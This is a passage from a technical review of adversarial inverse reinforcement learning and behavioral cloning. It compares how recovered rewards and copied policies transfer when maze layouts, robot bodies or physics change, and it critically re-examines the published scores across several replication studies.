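| GAIL | None recovered | Copied | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Oracle | True reward | Trained in the target | −8.45 | 315.5 |

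In the maze, state-only AIRL came within 0.37 of the oracle and was the only learner to reach the goal consistently. On their project page, Fu, Luo and Levine show a map of the reward AIRL recovered, which contains little shaping, and infer that the reward will work "no matter where the wall is placed". The map makes that prediction reasonable, but they tested only one change, from a route on the left to one on the right.

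State-action AIRL scored −31.2 in the maze, slightly worse than the copied policy's −29.9, even though it learned a reward and then trained a second policy in the new maze. This agrees with the theory. Fu and colleagues report that the agent followed its old path with both the copied policy and the state-action rewards.

State-only AIRL was the only learner that got the disabled ant to move forward. It found a new gait, in which the ant turned its body and crawled with its two hind legs. (In the paper the ant turns to face forward, but on the project page it turns around and crawls backward.) No demonstration contained this gait, so imitation alone could hardly have produced it. The other scores, between −41.4 and −58.8, all come from ants that failed to move forward, so the differences among these scores mean little.

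### How good was the ant's reward?

Fu and colleagues describe their transfer results as "optimal or near-optimal behavior". That description fits the maze result but not the ant result, where state-only AIRL scored 130.3, about 41% of the oracle's 315.5. This percentage depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, but measured from the copied policy's score of −58.8, state-only AIRL still closed only about 51% of the gap to the oracle.

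Fu and colleagues give no error bars, so the average also doesn't show what a typical run looked like. Five ants that each crawled at a moderate speed could average 130, but two that matched the oracle and three that scored zero would average about 126. The difference would matter to an engineer, because a reward that produces a mediocre gait every time has a different fault from one that produces a good gait two times in five.

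Some of the shortfall may have existed before the ant was disabled. In separate tests without any change of environment, the expert scored 1537.9 on the ant, AIRL with a state-action reward 1238.6, and AIRL with a state-only reward 1089.3. If those tests used the same ant and the same true reward, the state-only version scored only 71% as much as the expert even with four working legs. On Half-Cheetah, restricting the reward to the state had a larger effect, cutting AIRL's score by more than half. A designer who expects the dynamics to stay the same therefore has good reason to let the reward depend on the action. One who expects them to change has to weigh the lower score of a state-only reward against the risk that a state-action reward will produce an ant that doesn't move.

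Other possible causes are that the true reward penalized large motor commands or that the forgetting problem made the recovered reward hard to optimize from scratch. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. An abstract for *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists "questionable robustness in high-dimensional environments" among AIRL's practical difficulties.

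### What the comparisons isolate

The most informative comparison in the table is between the two AIRL rows, which used the same algorithm and differed only in whether the reward could depend on the action. Both versions trained a new policy in the target environment. State-only AIRL scored 130.3 on the ant and −8.82 in the maze, while state-action AIRL scored −41.4 and −31.2. Practice in the new environment therefore can't by itself explain why state-only AIRL beat the copied policy, since state-action AIRL also had that practice and still failed.

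The GAN-GCL rows are much less useful because GAN-GCL had trouble even when the environment did not change. On Half-Cheetah it scored −670.7, against −988.4 for random actions and 1811.2 for the expert. On a swimming robot it scored −10.6, against −11.5 for random actions and 141.1 for the expert. A state-only reward did not help GAN-GCL in either transfer task, but this is not evidence against the restriction, because a method that has not learned a good reward in the source environment cannot show whether good rewards transfer. Fu and colleagues make much the same point, writing that GAN-GCL can presumably learn disentangled rewards but performs poorly on the original task.

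The two methods also used different forms of reward in the continuous tasks. AIRL's g was linear, a weighted sum of its inputs, though its shaping term was a neural network. GAN-GCL's classifier was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. A linear state-only reward suits the task of running forward because it can give a large weight to forward speed, if that is one of the state variables, as it is in common versions of the simulator. It also has little room to encode a particular gait or route. Some of AIRL's success may therefore come from the simplicity of g and not from the missing action input. Fu and colleagues did not test a state-only neural network in place of g, so we can't tell from their results how a more flexible reward would have transferred.

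They chose network sizes and other settings by a grid search, but they do not say which score the search maximized. If it was the true return in the target environment, the results somewhat overstate how well IRL would work in practice, because someone who uses IRL for lack of a reward function could not run that search.

### The missing behavioral cloning row

Fu and colleagues did not test BC in any of the three settings. The only copied policy in the table is GAIL's, so these results are only indirect evidence about BC.

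That step is fairly safe for the direction of the result. GAIL had mostly matched or beaten BC in Ho and Ermon's tests. Fu and colleagues report that its policy was near-optimal on the intact ant, so its failure on the disabled ant came from the change of body, not poor imitation. GAIL also trains in the source environment, so it learns what to do in some states that the expert never visited. A cloned policy would have had no more information than GAIL about the new wall or the missing legs, and would probably have been less able to recover from a mistake.

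It is harder to say how much BC's performance would have dropped, because that depends on the number of demonstrations. Fu and colleagues report using 50 in the tests without a change of environment but don't give a number for the maze and the disabled ant. With few demonstrations, a BC policy might have failed on the intact ant as well.

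## Did later experiments reproduce the disabled-ant result?

Later experiments partly reproduced the result. A second team reran AIRL on the disabled ant, and the state-only reward again led to about 41% of the oracle's return. Two other state-only methods have come close to the original score. But three groups that paired AIRL with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm got poor results on the ant, and they offer conflicting explanations.

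### The closest repetition

In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) repeated both of Fu and colleagues' transfer tests to provide a baseline for a new method. Their oracle again used TRPO. The scores are mean true returns over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Learner | Inputs to the reward | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
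| AIRL | State | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.51 ± 27.31 |
| AIRL | State and action | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.12 ± 14.37 |
| EAIRL (the new method) | State and action | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.43 ± 43.17 |
| Oracle | True reward | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.66 ± 14.38 |

On the disabled ant, state-only AIRL achieved 40.6% of the oracle's return, compared with 41.3% in the original experiment. The state-action version did much worse in both tasks, as expected if its learned reward is entangled with the training dynamics.

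Unlike the original paper, this one reports standard deviations. The standard deviation across the five ants was 27, so the reward produced a mediocre gait every time. If two ants had matched the oracle and three had scored zero, it would have been over 200.

In the maze, state-only AIRL originally came within 0.37 of the oracle, but here it trails by 3.09. The gap grew because the new oracle is better; AIRL's score barely changed (−8.82 then, −8.07 now).

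Qureshi and colleagues attribute the ant's partial success to the true reward's penalty on large motor commands, which a state-only reward cannot represent. On video, their AIRL ants moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. The explanation is plausible, and training an oracle on the true reward without the penalty would test it. If that oracle also scored around 175, the missing penalty would account for the whole shortfall.

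They also tested how well each version imitated the expert on an ant with four working legs. State-action AIRL scored 645.90 and state-only AIRL 271.31, against 935.12 for the expert. State-action AIRL imitated the expert better but transferred worse, so a designer can't use scores in the source environment to choose between the two.

### A state-action reward that transferred

EAIRL, short for empowerment-regularized adversarial IRL, reached 81% of the oracle's return on the disabled ant with a reward that depends on the action. It relies on a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much the agent's next action can influence where it ends up:

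Φ(s) = max I(a; s' | s).

Here I is the mutual information between the action and the next state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. In the tiled room, a robot on an open tile can reach four different tiles, so its empowerment there is log 4. At the end of a corridor, three of the four moves leave it where it is, so only two outcomes are possible and its empowerment drops to log 2.

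AIRL learns its shaping potential without constraints, whereas EAIRL uses an estimate of empowerment, Φ(s), as the potential. EAIRL gets this estimate from a network q(a|s, s') that predicts which action led from state s to state s'. Training penalizes the policy for any gap between log π(a|s) + Φ(s) and β log q(a|s, s'), where β is a scaling constant. Qureshi and colleagues argue that this penalty keeps the policy from settling too early into a narrow copy of the demonstrations, and that the classifier then learns a more general reward.

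It is hard to see from the theory why this reward should transfer. If the policy matches the demonstrator's and the classifier reaches its optimum in a deterministic environment, then

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) − γΦ(s') + Φ(s),

where s' is the next state in the source environment. This reward contains both the demonstrator's policy and the old transitions, so it is thoroughly entangled. Perhaps the penalty moved training away from that optimum, or the networks never got there. Neither the *f-IRL* team nor Zhang and colleagues included EAIRL among their baselines, so the 81% rests on the word of the team that invented the method.

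### State-only rewards without AIRL's classifier

Fu and colleagues gave AIRL a linear reward on the ant, which left open whether the reward transferred because it ignored the action or because it was simple. *f-IRL* helps answer this because it used their ant code but represented its state-only reward as a neural network with two layers of 64 units.

Their method, f-IRL, compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state. It repeats three steps.

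1. Train a policy on the current reward with a maximum-entropy RL algorithm.
2. Train a classifier to tell the expert's states from the learner's. Its output gives an estimate of ρ_E(s)/ρ(s), the expert's frequency in a state divided by the learner's.
3. Adjust the reward so that the next policy's frequencies will be closer to the expert's.

The third step uses a gradient that the team derived:

∇L = (1/αT) cov( Σ h(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ(s_t)), Σ ∇r(s_t) ).

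Here L is the mismatch between the two sets of frequencies, α is the weight of the entropy bonus, T is the length of a trajectory, and h is a decreasing function (in one version, h(u) = −u). The sums run along a trajectory, and the covariance is taken across trajectories. Gradient descent on L raises the reward of states on trajectories that pass through many places the learner visits too rarely. In the tiled room, a learner that splits its trips between the two routes visits the detour too rarely, so the tiles on the detour gain reward. In high-dimensional tasks, an untrained learner's trajectories contain little useful signal, so the team mixed in expert trajectories.

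Unlike AIRL, this method needs no shaping term. The RL algorithm computes the long-run values in step 1, so the reward network can depend on the state alone.

On the disabled ant, the f-IRL reward led to a return of 141.1. The team also ran maximum-entropy IRL with the same kind of network and got 145.5, slightly more than with their own method. Both are a little above the original 130.3. A linear reward is therefore not necessary, although the team limited the network's output to between −10 and 10 and penalized large weights.

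Several details of the comparison are unreliable.

- One appendix gives the number of demonstrations as 16 and another as 32.
- The team took the AIRL and GAIL scores from Fu and colleagues, and apparently copied GAIL's from the wrong column. They list −29.9, which is GAIL's score in the maze. On the ant it scored −58.8.
- The true-reward score, 315.5, is also identical to Fu and colleagues' figure.
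- A second comparison credits f-IRL with 232.5. That is the best single run, with up to 50 demonstrations, beside the same averages for the other methods. The team attributes the improvement to the extra demonstrations, but choosing the best run would raise the score without them.

### What happened when researchers replaced TRPO

Fu and colleagues trained their policies with TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it learns only from experience collected by the current policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a simpler algorithm related to TRPO. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which many researchers now prefer for simulated robots, is off-policy. It reuses stored experience, so it needs less new data. It also adds a bonus to the reward for keeping the policy's actions random.

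*f-IRL* reports that its implementation of AIRL with SAC could not match the published score on the disabled ant. The implementation also performed poorly when the robot's body stayed the same. Its policies reached 19% of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah and at most 1% on three other simulated robots, "even after tremendous tuning".

In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) tried four ways of combining AIRL and SAC on the intact ant, with one random seed. The best gave SAC the state-only reward g directly, without the shaping terms or the −log π term that AIRL normally adds. With 50 demonstrations and ten seeds, this version matched or beat a strong imitation method on standard robots. However, its reward failed to get the disabled ant walking. In the shifted maze, the agent reached the goal, but results varied widely between runs.

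Zhang and colleagues designed the most informative test. They learned AIRL rewards with either PPO or SAC, then re-optimized each reward with either PPO or SAC, which gives four combinations. They tried these on five changes of environment, with five seeds each:

- from the original maze to the one with the moved wall
- from the original maze to a more complicated one, PointMaze-Multi
- from another complicated maze, PointMaze-Double, to PointMaze-Multi
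- from the ant to the disabled ant
- from the ant to one with legs twice as long.

Learning the reward with PPO and re-optimizing it with SAC worked best overall and came close to an oracle trained with SAC. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm re-optimized them. Using PPO for both steps did well in the original maze but scored lower than the PPO-then-SAC combination elsewhere. Since both combinations used the same rewards, the lower scores must come from the second round of training.

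Earlier in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that a bad reward cannot produce a good policy, so it is enough to ensure that the policy is good. They also show that SAC imitates faster and better than PPO on four standard robots. But SAC's rewards transferred worse than PPO's, which is hard to reconcile with their argument.

Zhang and colleagues' imitation results also conflict with the f-IRL team's. They got AIRL with SAC close to expert level on Half-Cheetah and on two of the robots where the f-IRL team got almost nothing. They trained the policy for several rounds between classifier updates and collected demonstrations in a buffer of a million steps. The f-IRL team used at most 16 trajectories and alternated between updating the policy and the reward. Much of AIRL's reputation for instability may result from choices like these.

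### Why would SAC spoil the reward?

Zhang and colleagues blame the entropy bonus. They derive that a state-only reward learned with SAC has the form

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γα E[log π(a'|s')].

The last term is the average log-probability of the demonstrator's next action, multiplied by γ and the weight α of the entropy bonus. It depends on the demonstrator's policy and the source dynamics, so it would entangle the reward with both.

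However, the derivation gives the learner an entropy bonus and the demonstrator none. The term cancels if the demonstrator's values include the same bonus, as maximum-entropy IRL assumes. It also vanishes if the demonstrator always takes a single best action, because that action has probability 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The f-IRL experiment is also evidence against the explanation. The expert and the learners were all trained with SAC, yet the rewards from f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL still transferred about as well as the original AIRL reward.

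A later paper by two of the same researchers, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the advice to learn the reward with PPO and re-optimize with SAC, but now attributes the trouble to off-policy training. According to this account, off-policy algorithms correct for old data by weighting each sample by π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), where π_b is the policy that collected it. The weight always averages 1, but it varies whenever the two policies differ, which makes the updates noisy. However, the SAC update, as Arnob writes it out, contains no such weight, which is a problem for this explanation.

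A simpler possibility is that SAC counts the entropy bonus twice. The reward that AIRL gives its policy is f − log π, which already includes one bonus, and SAC adds another. The policy then ends up more random than the demonstrator's even when f is right, and the classifier keeps adjusting f to compensate. This would fit the f-IRL team's results, because f-IRL's reward has no −log π term, and Arnob's finding that SAC imitated much better without that term. But Arnob's reward still failed on the disabled ant, so double counting can't be the only problem.

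### Rewards that depend on the learner's own policy

An entangled reward depends on the source dynamics. An adversarial reward can also depend on the learner's final policy, in which case it may fail even if the dynamics stay the same.

An appendix to *f-IRL* contains the algebra. For any given learner, the best possible classifier outputs ρ_E(s, a)/(ρ_E(s, a) + ρ(s, a)), where ρ_E and ρ are the expert's and the learner's occupancies. Setting this equal to AIRL's formula gives

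exp(f(s, a)) = π(a|s) · ρ_E(s, a)/ρ(s, a).

The learner's occupancy ρ(s, a) is its frequency in the state, ρ(s), times π(a|s). The expert's divides in the same way, so the equation becomes

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ(s)).

The second term reflects the learner's behavior rather than the task. If the learner visits a tile twice as often as the expert, f is lower there by log 2, or 0.69, even if the tile is as good as any other. The term disappears once the learner visits every state as often as the expert. In states that neither of them visits, the ratio is 0/0, and the training data do not constrain f.

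The same algebra suggests another reason off-policy training might harm AIRL. Arnob trained the classifier on stored steps from older policies, but the formula uses the current policy's probability, π(a|s). This adds log(π(a|s)/π_b(a|s)) to f for those steps, where π_b is the probability under the older policies. Unlike the state ratio, this term can depend on the action. It would distort f even after the learner had become identical to the expert, as long as old steps remained in the store.

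Luo and colleagues attribute policy dependence to catastrophic forgetting, which Fu and colleagues tried to reduce by keeping samples from earlier rounds. The final classifier can score policies close to the last one, but an untrained ant twitches and falls into poses that the classifier hasn't been trained on for thousands of rounds. Its scores for those poses may lead the ant to learn the wrong behavior.

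Training a new policy from scratch on the recovered reward in the unchanged source environment helps to separate the two problems, because entanglement does no harm there. An entangled reward still explains the expert's behavior under the source dynamics. *f-IRL* reports this test for rewards learned from a single demonstration. Depending on the robot, new policies reached between 82% and 102% of the expert's return with f-IRL rewards, and between 79% and 96% with maximum-entropy IRL rewards. AIRL's reward was tested only on Half-Cheetah, where the new policy scored −3% of the expert's return, compared with 19% for the policy AIRL had trained alongside that reward. A weak reward was to be expected from such weak imitation, but the further drop suggests that the reward was less useful to a new policy than to the one trained with it.

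Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that policy dependence need not be severe. They took rewards from six points late in PPO training, between 4 and 5 million steps in the mazes and between 9 and 10 million on the ant, and all transferred consistently well. The policies were probably similar by then, so the test covers a narrow range of learners. The more informative result is that these rewards could guide new policies in changed environments at all.

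Luo and colleagues keep the old classifiers instead of old samples, and use an ensemble of them as the reward. Early classifiers can still distinguish the expert from a beginner, and later ones can distinguish it from a competent imitator. A new policy progresses from beginner to competent imitator as it learns.

Their method, dynamics-agnostic discriminator-ensemble reward learning (DARL), is also meant to remove entanglement while keeping the action as an input. Separate networks encode the state and the action, because a joint encoder could work out the transition internally. A third network is trained to predict the next state from the two codes. The encoders are trained to make that network bad at predicting the true next state and good at predicting wrong ones, obtained by shuffling the data.

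If the codes contained nothing about the next state, they would lose most of the information the reward needs. A reward for running has to depend on forward speed, and an ant's current forward speed is a good predictor of its speed a moment later. The method therefore has to strike a balance. In four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, Luo and colleagues report that DARL earned higher returns than other adversarial methods and learned rewards that agreed better with the true one. Since DARL combines an ensemble with the new encoders, we can't tell from a higher overall return which of them caused the improvement.

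Zhang and colleagues describe a different approach, BC-IRL (Szot and colleagues, 2023), which evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. BC-IRL adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations better, whereas maximum-entropy methods raise the reward around the demonstrations. A reward that only separates the expert from a near-expert would do badly by this standard if each policy were trained from scratch, but not if training could start from the previous policy.

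### How much of the disagreement comes from the setup?

Arnob suggests that the leg lengths of Fu and colleagues' disabled ant may have made it easier for the original agent to relearn walking, and that tuning them might also help the off-policy version. In that ant, two legs are shorter and the other two longer, and the joints of the disabled legs are about 150 times harder to move.

The lengths may well matter, but they can't explain why the two experiments had different results, because Arnob used the same disabled ant. The body also wasn't too hard for SAC, which reached an average return of 1,089 on it when trained on the true reward.

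A more likely cause is that Arnob continued training the old policy in the target environment instead of training a new one. Arnob notes that a policy trained on one task does little exploring, so an ant that starts with a well-established four-legged gait may never discover a two-legged crawl. In the maze, starting each attempt from a random state improved the results and made them more consistent, which also suggests that too little exploration was the problem. Forgetting is a less likely cause, because the stored steps could keep early behavior in the classifier's training data, and the old policy would begin in states that this data covered well.

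Arnob's SAC score also changes how the other results look.

| Experiment | Algorithm behind the oracle | Oracle on the disabled ant | Best result with a state-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | TRPO | 315.5 | 130.3 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | TRPO | 432.66 | 175.51 |
| *f-IRL* | TRPO (apparently Fu and colleagues' figure) | 315.5 | 145.5 |
| Arnob | SAC | 1,089 | Failed to relearn walking |

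The f-IRL paper trained its ants with SAC but compared them with an oracle that Fu and colleagues had trained with TRPO. Its score of 145.5 is 46% of that oracle's score, but it would be only 13% of the score of Arnob's SAC oracle if Arnob's episodes had the same length and scoring. That comparison is reasonable because both papers used Fu and colleagues' code, though neither paper makes it. The original 41% may also be high partly because the oracle's score was modest. This doesn't affect the finding that state-only AIRL beats state-action AIRL, since both were compared with the same oracle.

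Zhang and colleagues did train their oracle with SAC, so the near-oracle return they report on the disabled ant is a stronger claim than any in the table. They present it as learning curves, and their ant derives from a standard version of the simulator, so one can't compare their scores directly with the others. Their long-legged ant partly provides the wider range of bodies that Arnob asked for. But it still has four working legs and may need to change its gait much less than an ant that has lost two.

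## How does behavioral cloning itself fare against a re-optimized reward?

The maze and ant experiments either used GAIL's policy to represent cloning or compared one recovered reward with another. Few researchers have directly compared plain behavioral cloning with a re-optimized reward after changing the dynamics. Their results are more mixed than the usual summary suggests. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for example, presents IRL as "a more generalizable alternative" to cloning. Cloning did better in one family of random environments, and it did about as well in a block-stacking task when only the number of blocks changed, but it failed when one block became immovable. In unseen houses, the recovered reward did clearly better, but only for an agent with a complete map.

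### When should a copied policy survive?

A natural explanation is that copying survives if the best action in each state stays the same. This can be made exact. Let V* and Q* be the best achievable values in the target environment under the true reward. If the copied policy starts there in s₀, passes through s₁, s₂, … and takes actions a₀, a₁, …, its suboptimality is

V*(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[ Σ γ^t (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)) ].

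Each term in the sum is the expected return lost by taking the copied action once and acting optimally afterwards. The formula holds because Q*(s_t, a_t) is the reward for that step plus γ times the expected V* of the next state, so the V* terms cancel between successive steps, as the potentials do in reward shaping. If every copied action is still optimal, every term is zero and the copied policy loses no return.

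In the tiled room with the lengthened detour, all of the copied robot's suboptimality of 2 came from one wrong choice at the fork. A wall across the detour would do far more damage, because a robot that kept driving into it would lose 1 at every step until the trial ended. The number of states with a new best action therefore matters less than how much reward the old action loses there and how often the copied robot repeats it.

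The sum also includes the states that the copy visits in the target environment, which may differ from those in the demonstrations. So a policy cloned from a few trips may fail where an exact copy of the expert's whole policy would not, even if the best action in every state stays the same.

The reward affects how easily a change in dynamics changes the best action. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Suppose one action gives an immediate reward of 2 and another gives 0.5, and the states they can reach never differ in value by more than 1. The first action is then better whatever the transition probabilities are. If the reward depends only on the current state, both actions give the same immediate reward, so their ranking depends entirely on where they lead. Behavioral cloning should therefore be most fragile under state-only rewards,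 which are also the rewards AIRL's guarantees cover.

### Random environments with altered probabilities

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) tested this explanation most directly, in *Learning from Demonstrations*. They generated 100 random environments with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions, and 2 to 5 possible next states for each action. In each environment, the learners saw one expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps. To test the learners, Piot and colleagues redrew the transition probabilities 50 times per environment but kept the same possible next states for each action.

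Behavioral cloning used a classifier that predicted the expert's action from the state. Two IRL methods, structured classification-based IRL (SCIRL) and relative entropy IRL, recovered rewards from the same trajectory. Relative entropy IRL also received 50 short trajectories of random actions. Piot and colleagues then optimized the recovered rewards by policy iteration, an exact planning method that uses all of the target environment's transition probabilities. The classifier received no information about that environment.

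They repeated the experiment with three kinds of true reward:

- a dense reward, with a random number for every state-action pair
- a sparse reward, in which at most one pair in fifty pays anything
- a state-only reward, with a random number for every state.

As a control, they also ran the source expert's complete policy, unchanged, in every altered environment. This policy contains no copying errors, so its loss comes only from the change in which actions are best. Its performance is also the best that could be expected of a copied policy.

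With dense rewards, the expert's old policy stayed close to the optimum, and cloning did better than both IRL methods. With sparse rewards, both IRL methods outperformed the expert's old policy once the demonstration was long enough, so they beat even a perfect copy of it. With state-only rewards, they outperformed it after a shorter demonstration, and the cloned policy and the expert's old policy both did much worse than before. Piot and colleagues present these results as curves, so the margins can only be estimated roughly.

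Since the probabilities changed in the same way under all three rewards, the control supports the explanation. Copying held up only where the old actions remained nearly optimal. This explanation can't account for the whole difference, because the recovered rewards also varied in quality. A dense reward here consists of 250 to 1,000 unrelated numbers, and a 500-step trajectory provides little information about most of them. A state-only reward has at most 100 numbers. With dense rewards, copying therefore had two advantages: its policy was still good, and IRL had recovered a poor reward. Better IRL could have removed the second advantage, but it could not have improved much on a policy that was already nearly optimal.

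The ranking of the methods also partly reflects their performance in the source environments. Even before the dynamics changed, cloning did better than IRL with dense rewards as the demonstrations grew longer, and IRL did better with state-only rewards.

Piot and colleagues had begun with a theoretical argument that estimating a reward only adds errors. They proved that a cloned policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits loses at most

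2ε‖R‖ / (1 − γ)²,

where ‖R‖ is the size of the largest reward. With their discount factor of 0.99 this comes to 20,000ε‖R‖. No policy can lose more than 200‖R‖, so the bound is uninformative until the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. They compare it with a bound for SCIRL that limits a different quantity, namely how far the expert falls short of the best policy under the recovered reward. A reward of zero everywhere would get a perfect score on that measure. Neither bound covers a change in the dynamics, so the experiments are the better guide.

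### More blocks, and a block that won't move

Munzer, Piot and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains*, compared behavioral cloning with IRL in blocks world, where an agent moves blocks one at a time. In the "stack" task, the true reward is 1 when all the blocks form one tower. In "unstack", it is 1 when they all lie on the floor. The learners describe each state by relations such as on(X, Y) and clear(X), which means that nothing lies on block X, so a rule learned with five blocks can also apply to six.

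The two learners share their first step, which makes the comparison unusually clean. From 15 expert trajectories, a tree-based classifier learns a score q(s, a) for every action, and the copied policy takes the action with the highest score. The IRL method treats the same scores as long-run values and works backward to the reward that would produce them:

r̂ = q(s, a) − γ max_b q(s', b).

It computes r̂ for the expert's steps and for 300 random steps, adds a shaping term chosen to leave few distinct reward values, and fits a small decision tree to the result.

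Munzer and colleagues first changed the number of blocks between training and testing. The agent could plan exactly with the recovered reward in the new world, but it did no better than the copied policy. On the stack task, the change in size caused almost no loss. Every state in the larger world is new, but the best move, expressed in relations, is still to put a clear block on the tower. A copied policy can therefore work in states nobody demonstrated if its inputs describe those states in terms that keep the best action the same.

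In the unstack task, demonstrations with four blocks left the reward ambiguous. The learner might reward having four clear blocks or having no block on top of another. Both explain the demonstrations, but in a six-block world the first is satisfied before every block is unstacked. A mixture of demonstrations with four and five blocks produced a reward that worked with six.

In another test, the agent learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, starting from the classifier's scores. After 50,000 interactions, Munzer and colleagues fixed one block in place, so that any complete tower had to stand on it. The agent with the recovered reward returned to a satisfactory policy, but the copied policy's performance stayed low. None of the relations marks a block as immovable, so the copied policy could not account for the change and probably kept choosing the same impossible move. Also, only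 the agent with the recovered reward could keep learning after the change.

The recovered reward transferred better when Munzer and colleagues limited its decision tree to a depth of two instead of four. Simplicity may have helped, as it may have with AIRL's linear reward on the ant. But in the stack task with 15 blocks, a depth of two removed parts of the reward that the agent needed. That task was hard enough that the classifier agreed with the expert's best actions in only about 80% of states.

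In the 15-block world, which has about 6.6 × 10¹³ states, IRL sometimes did worse than the copied policy. On the unstack task, the copied policy chose correctly in every tested state, while the reward learned from that same world gave correct actions in about 85%. Rewards learned from four and five blocks and then applied to 15 gave correct actions in more than 98% of tested states on both tasks. A planner using those rewards reached the goal and stayed there in more than 95% of trials.

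### Unseen houses

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) tested cloning in new houses. Their simulated robot received a command such as "go to the cup" or "move the cup to the bed", and saw its surroundings as four small images labeled by object type. Of the 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, they used 1,004 for training and held out 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 tasks in new houses.

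The IRL method learned one reward network for all the tasks from 10 demonstrations of each. The network's inputs are the images and the command, so it can score places in new houses. The cloned policy used nearly the same network, but Fu and colleagues gave it better training data, the exact optimal action probabilities instead of sampled demonstrations. In the new houses, the cloned policy had only the images, the command, its orientation, and whether it was holding the object, while the planner that optimized the learned reward had the complete layout.

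The comparison also includes a GAIL classifier used as a reward and, as the oracle, a network trained directly on the true reward. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Learner | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| GAIL classifier, re-optimized | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| IRL reward, re-optimized | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
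| Oracle | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

In the new houses, the recovered reward beat cloning by 27.9 points, barely more than its 26.6-point lead on the training tasks. The relative gap widened more, because cloning kept only 21% of its training success rate while the IRL reward kept 54%.

Cloning's weak score on the training tasks fits the same explanation. Even during training, the best action for a given view changed from house to house. For example, two doorways in different houses can look alike, but the cup may be to the left in one and to the right in the other. A policy that sees only the current view can't choose correctly in both unless it recognizes the house. The reward avoids this conflict because a cup is the goal wherever it is, and the planner finds the route. Fu and colleagues likewise attribute cloning's poor results to the need to learn a mapping from language to house layouts.

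Re-optimizing the GAIL classifier gave 28.3%, about 70% of the way from cloning's score to the IRL reward's. At its optimum, a GAIL classifier would be useless as a reward, but this one, which covered a thousand tasks, evidently still carried some information about the goals. Much of the advantage over cloning therefore came from having a map and some signal to plan with, and a smaller part came from IRL's better reward.

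IRL's advantage over cloning disappeared without the map. When Fu and colleagues re-optimized the same IRL reward with a deep Q-network (DQN), which has to discover the layout by trial and error, the success rate in new houses fell from 36.4% to 8.0%, just below cloning's 8.5%. Even the oracle's reward reached only 9.2% under the same conditions, so the reward's quality was not the main obstacle. The difficulty was exploration, because a robot that wanders at random almost never finds the cup.

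Fu and colleagues then added a shaping term that guided the DQN toward the goal, though computing the term requires the layout. The oracle's success rate rose to 57.5%, but the IRL reward's rose only to 14.9%. They suggest that the IRL reward is noisier. Small false rewards don't mislead a planner that accounts for the large reward at the goal, but they can trap an agent that hasn't found the goal yet.

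### Different bodies and altered physics

Chen, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, tested learners whose abilities differ from the demonstrator's. They write that behavioral cloning often generalizes poorly when the decision process changes, but they didn't include it in their tests of such a change, which compared two methods that learn costs from demonstrations.

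The tests used a 9 × 9 grid and 100 demonstrated trips for training. The demonstrator always moved as intended. In one test, the learner moved as intended with a probability between 0.9 and 0.5. In the other, it faced 20 to 60 obstacles that the demonstrator could pass through. The new method chose the learner's policy through a game against an adversary, which proposes the demonstrator that is hardest to imitate among those matching the recorded feature counts. The learner tries to stay as close to that demonstrator's positions as its weaker abilities allow. The new method did better than maximum margin planning, an older method that looks for rewards under which the demonstrated path outscores every alternative by a margin.

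Chen and colleagues scored the learner by its distance from the demonstrator's position, not by the true return. A slower robot may achieve the same goal best by a different route, which this measure would count as an error. Even if they had included a cloned policy, the experiment would have tested path-following more than reward transfer.

They did test supervised copying on another task, where the dynamics stayed the same. After seeing 23 sequences filmed by a human operator, a program had to turn a camera to follow high-school basketball games. Regression on the players' positions gave jerky movements. Regression that also used the previous camera angle began well but then drifted away from the operator's path, another case of compounding error. The adversarial method followed the operator more closely than either, but maximum margin planning, which also learns a cost, did much worse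 than all the regressions.

Studies that alter physics parameters indicate more clearly what a copied policy can achieve, although the ones below report results for adversarial imitators, not BC. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) reports that an expert ant policy trained to walk under normal gravity failed under half gravity. Because this was the expert's own policy, scarce demonstrations or a poor fit can't explain the failure, and a cloned version could hardly have done better.

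GAIL also failed under half gravity, even though it trained there and only had to match the expert's states. Training in the target environment is not enough if the learner is still trained to reproduce the old motion. An ant at half gravity may be unable to move through the same sequence of positions and speeds, or may walk better with a different one. The re-optimized rewards had an advantage on the disabled ant because they allowed a new gait.

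*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) varied the learner's density, gravity or joint friction, and found that imitation became harder as the ratio of the learner's value to the expert's moved away from 1. A method that matched only the states the expert visited did well in several cases. Methods that matched the transitions between states had more difficulty, as expected, because the transitions had changed. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) also varied friction and mass. Some of its results use the setting of the method that worked best at each mismatch, so they are probably better than a user could expect without access to the target scores.

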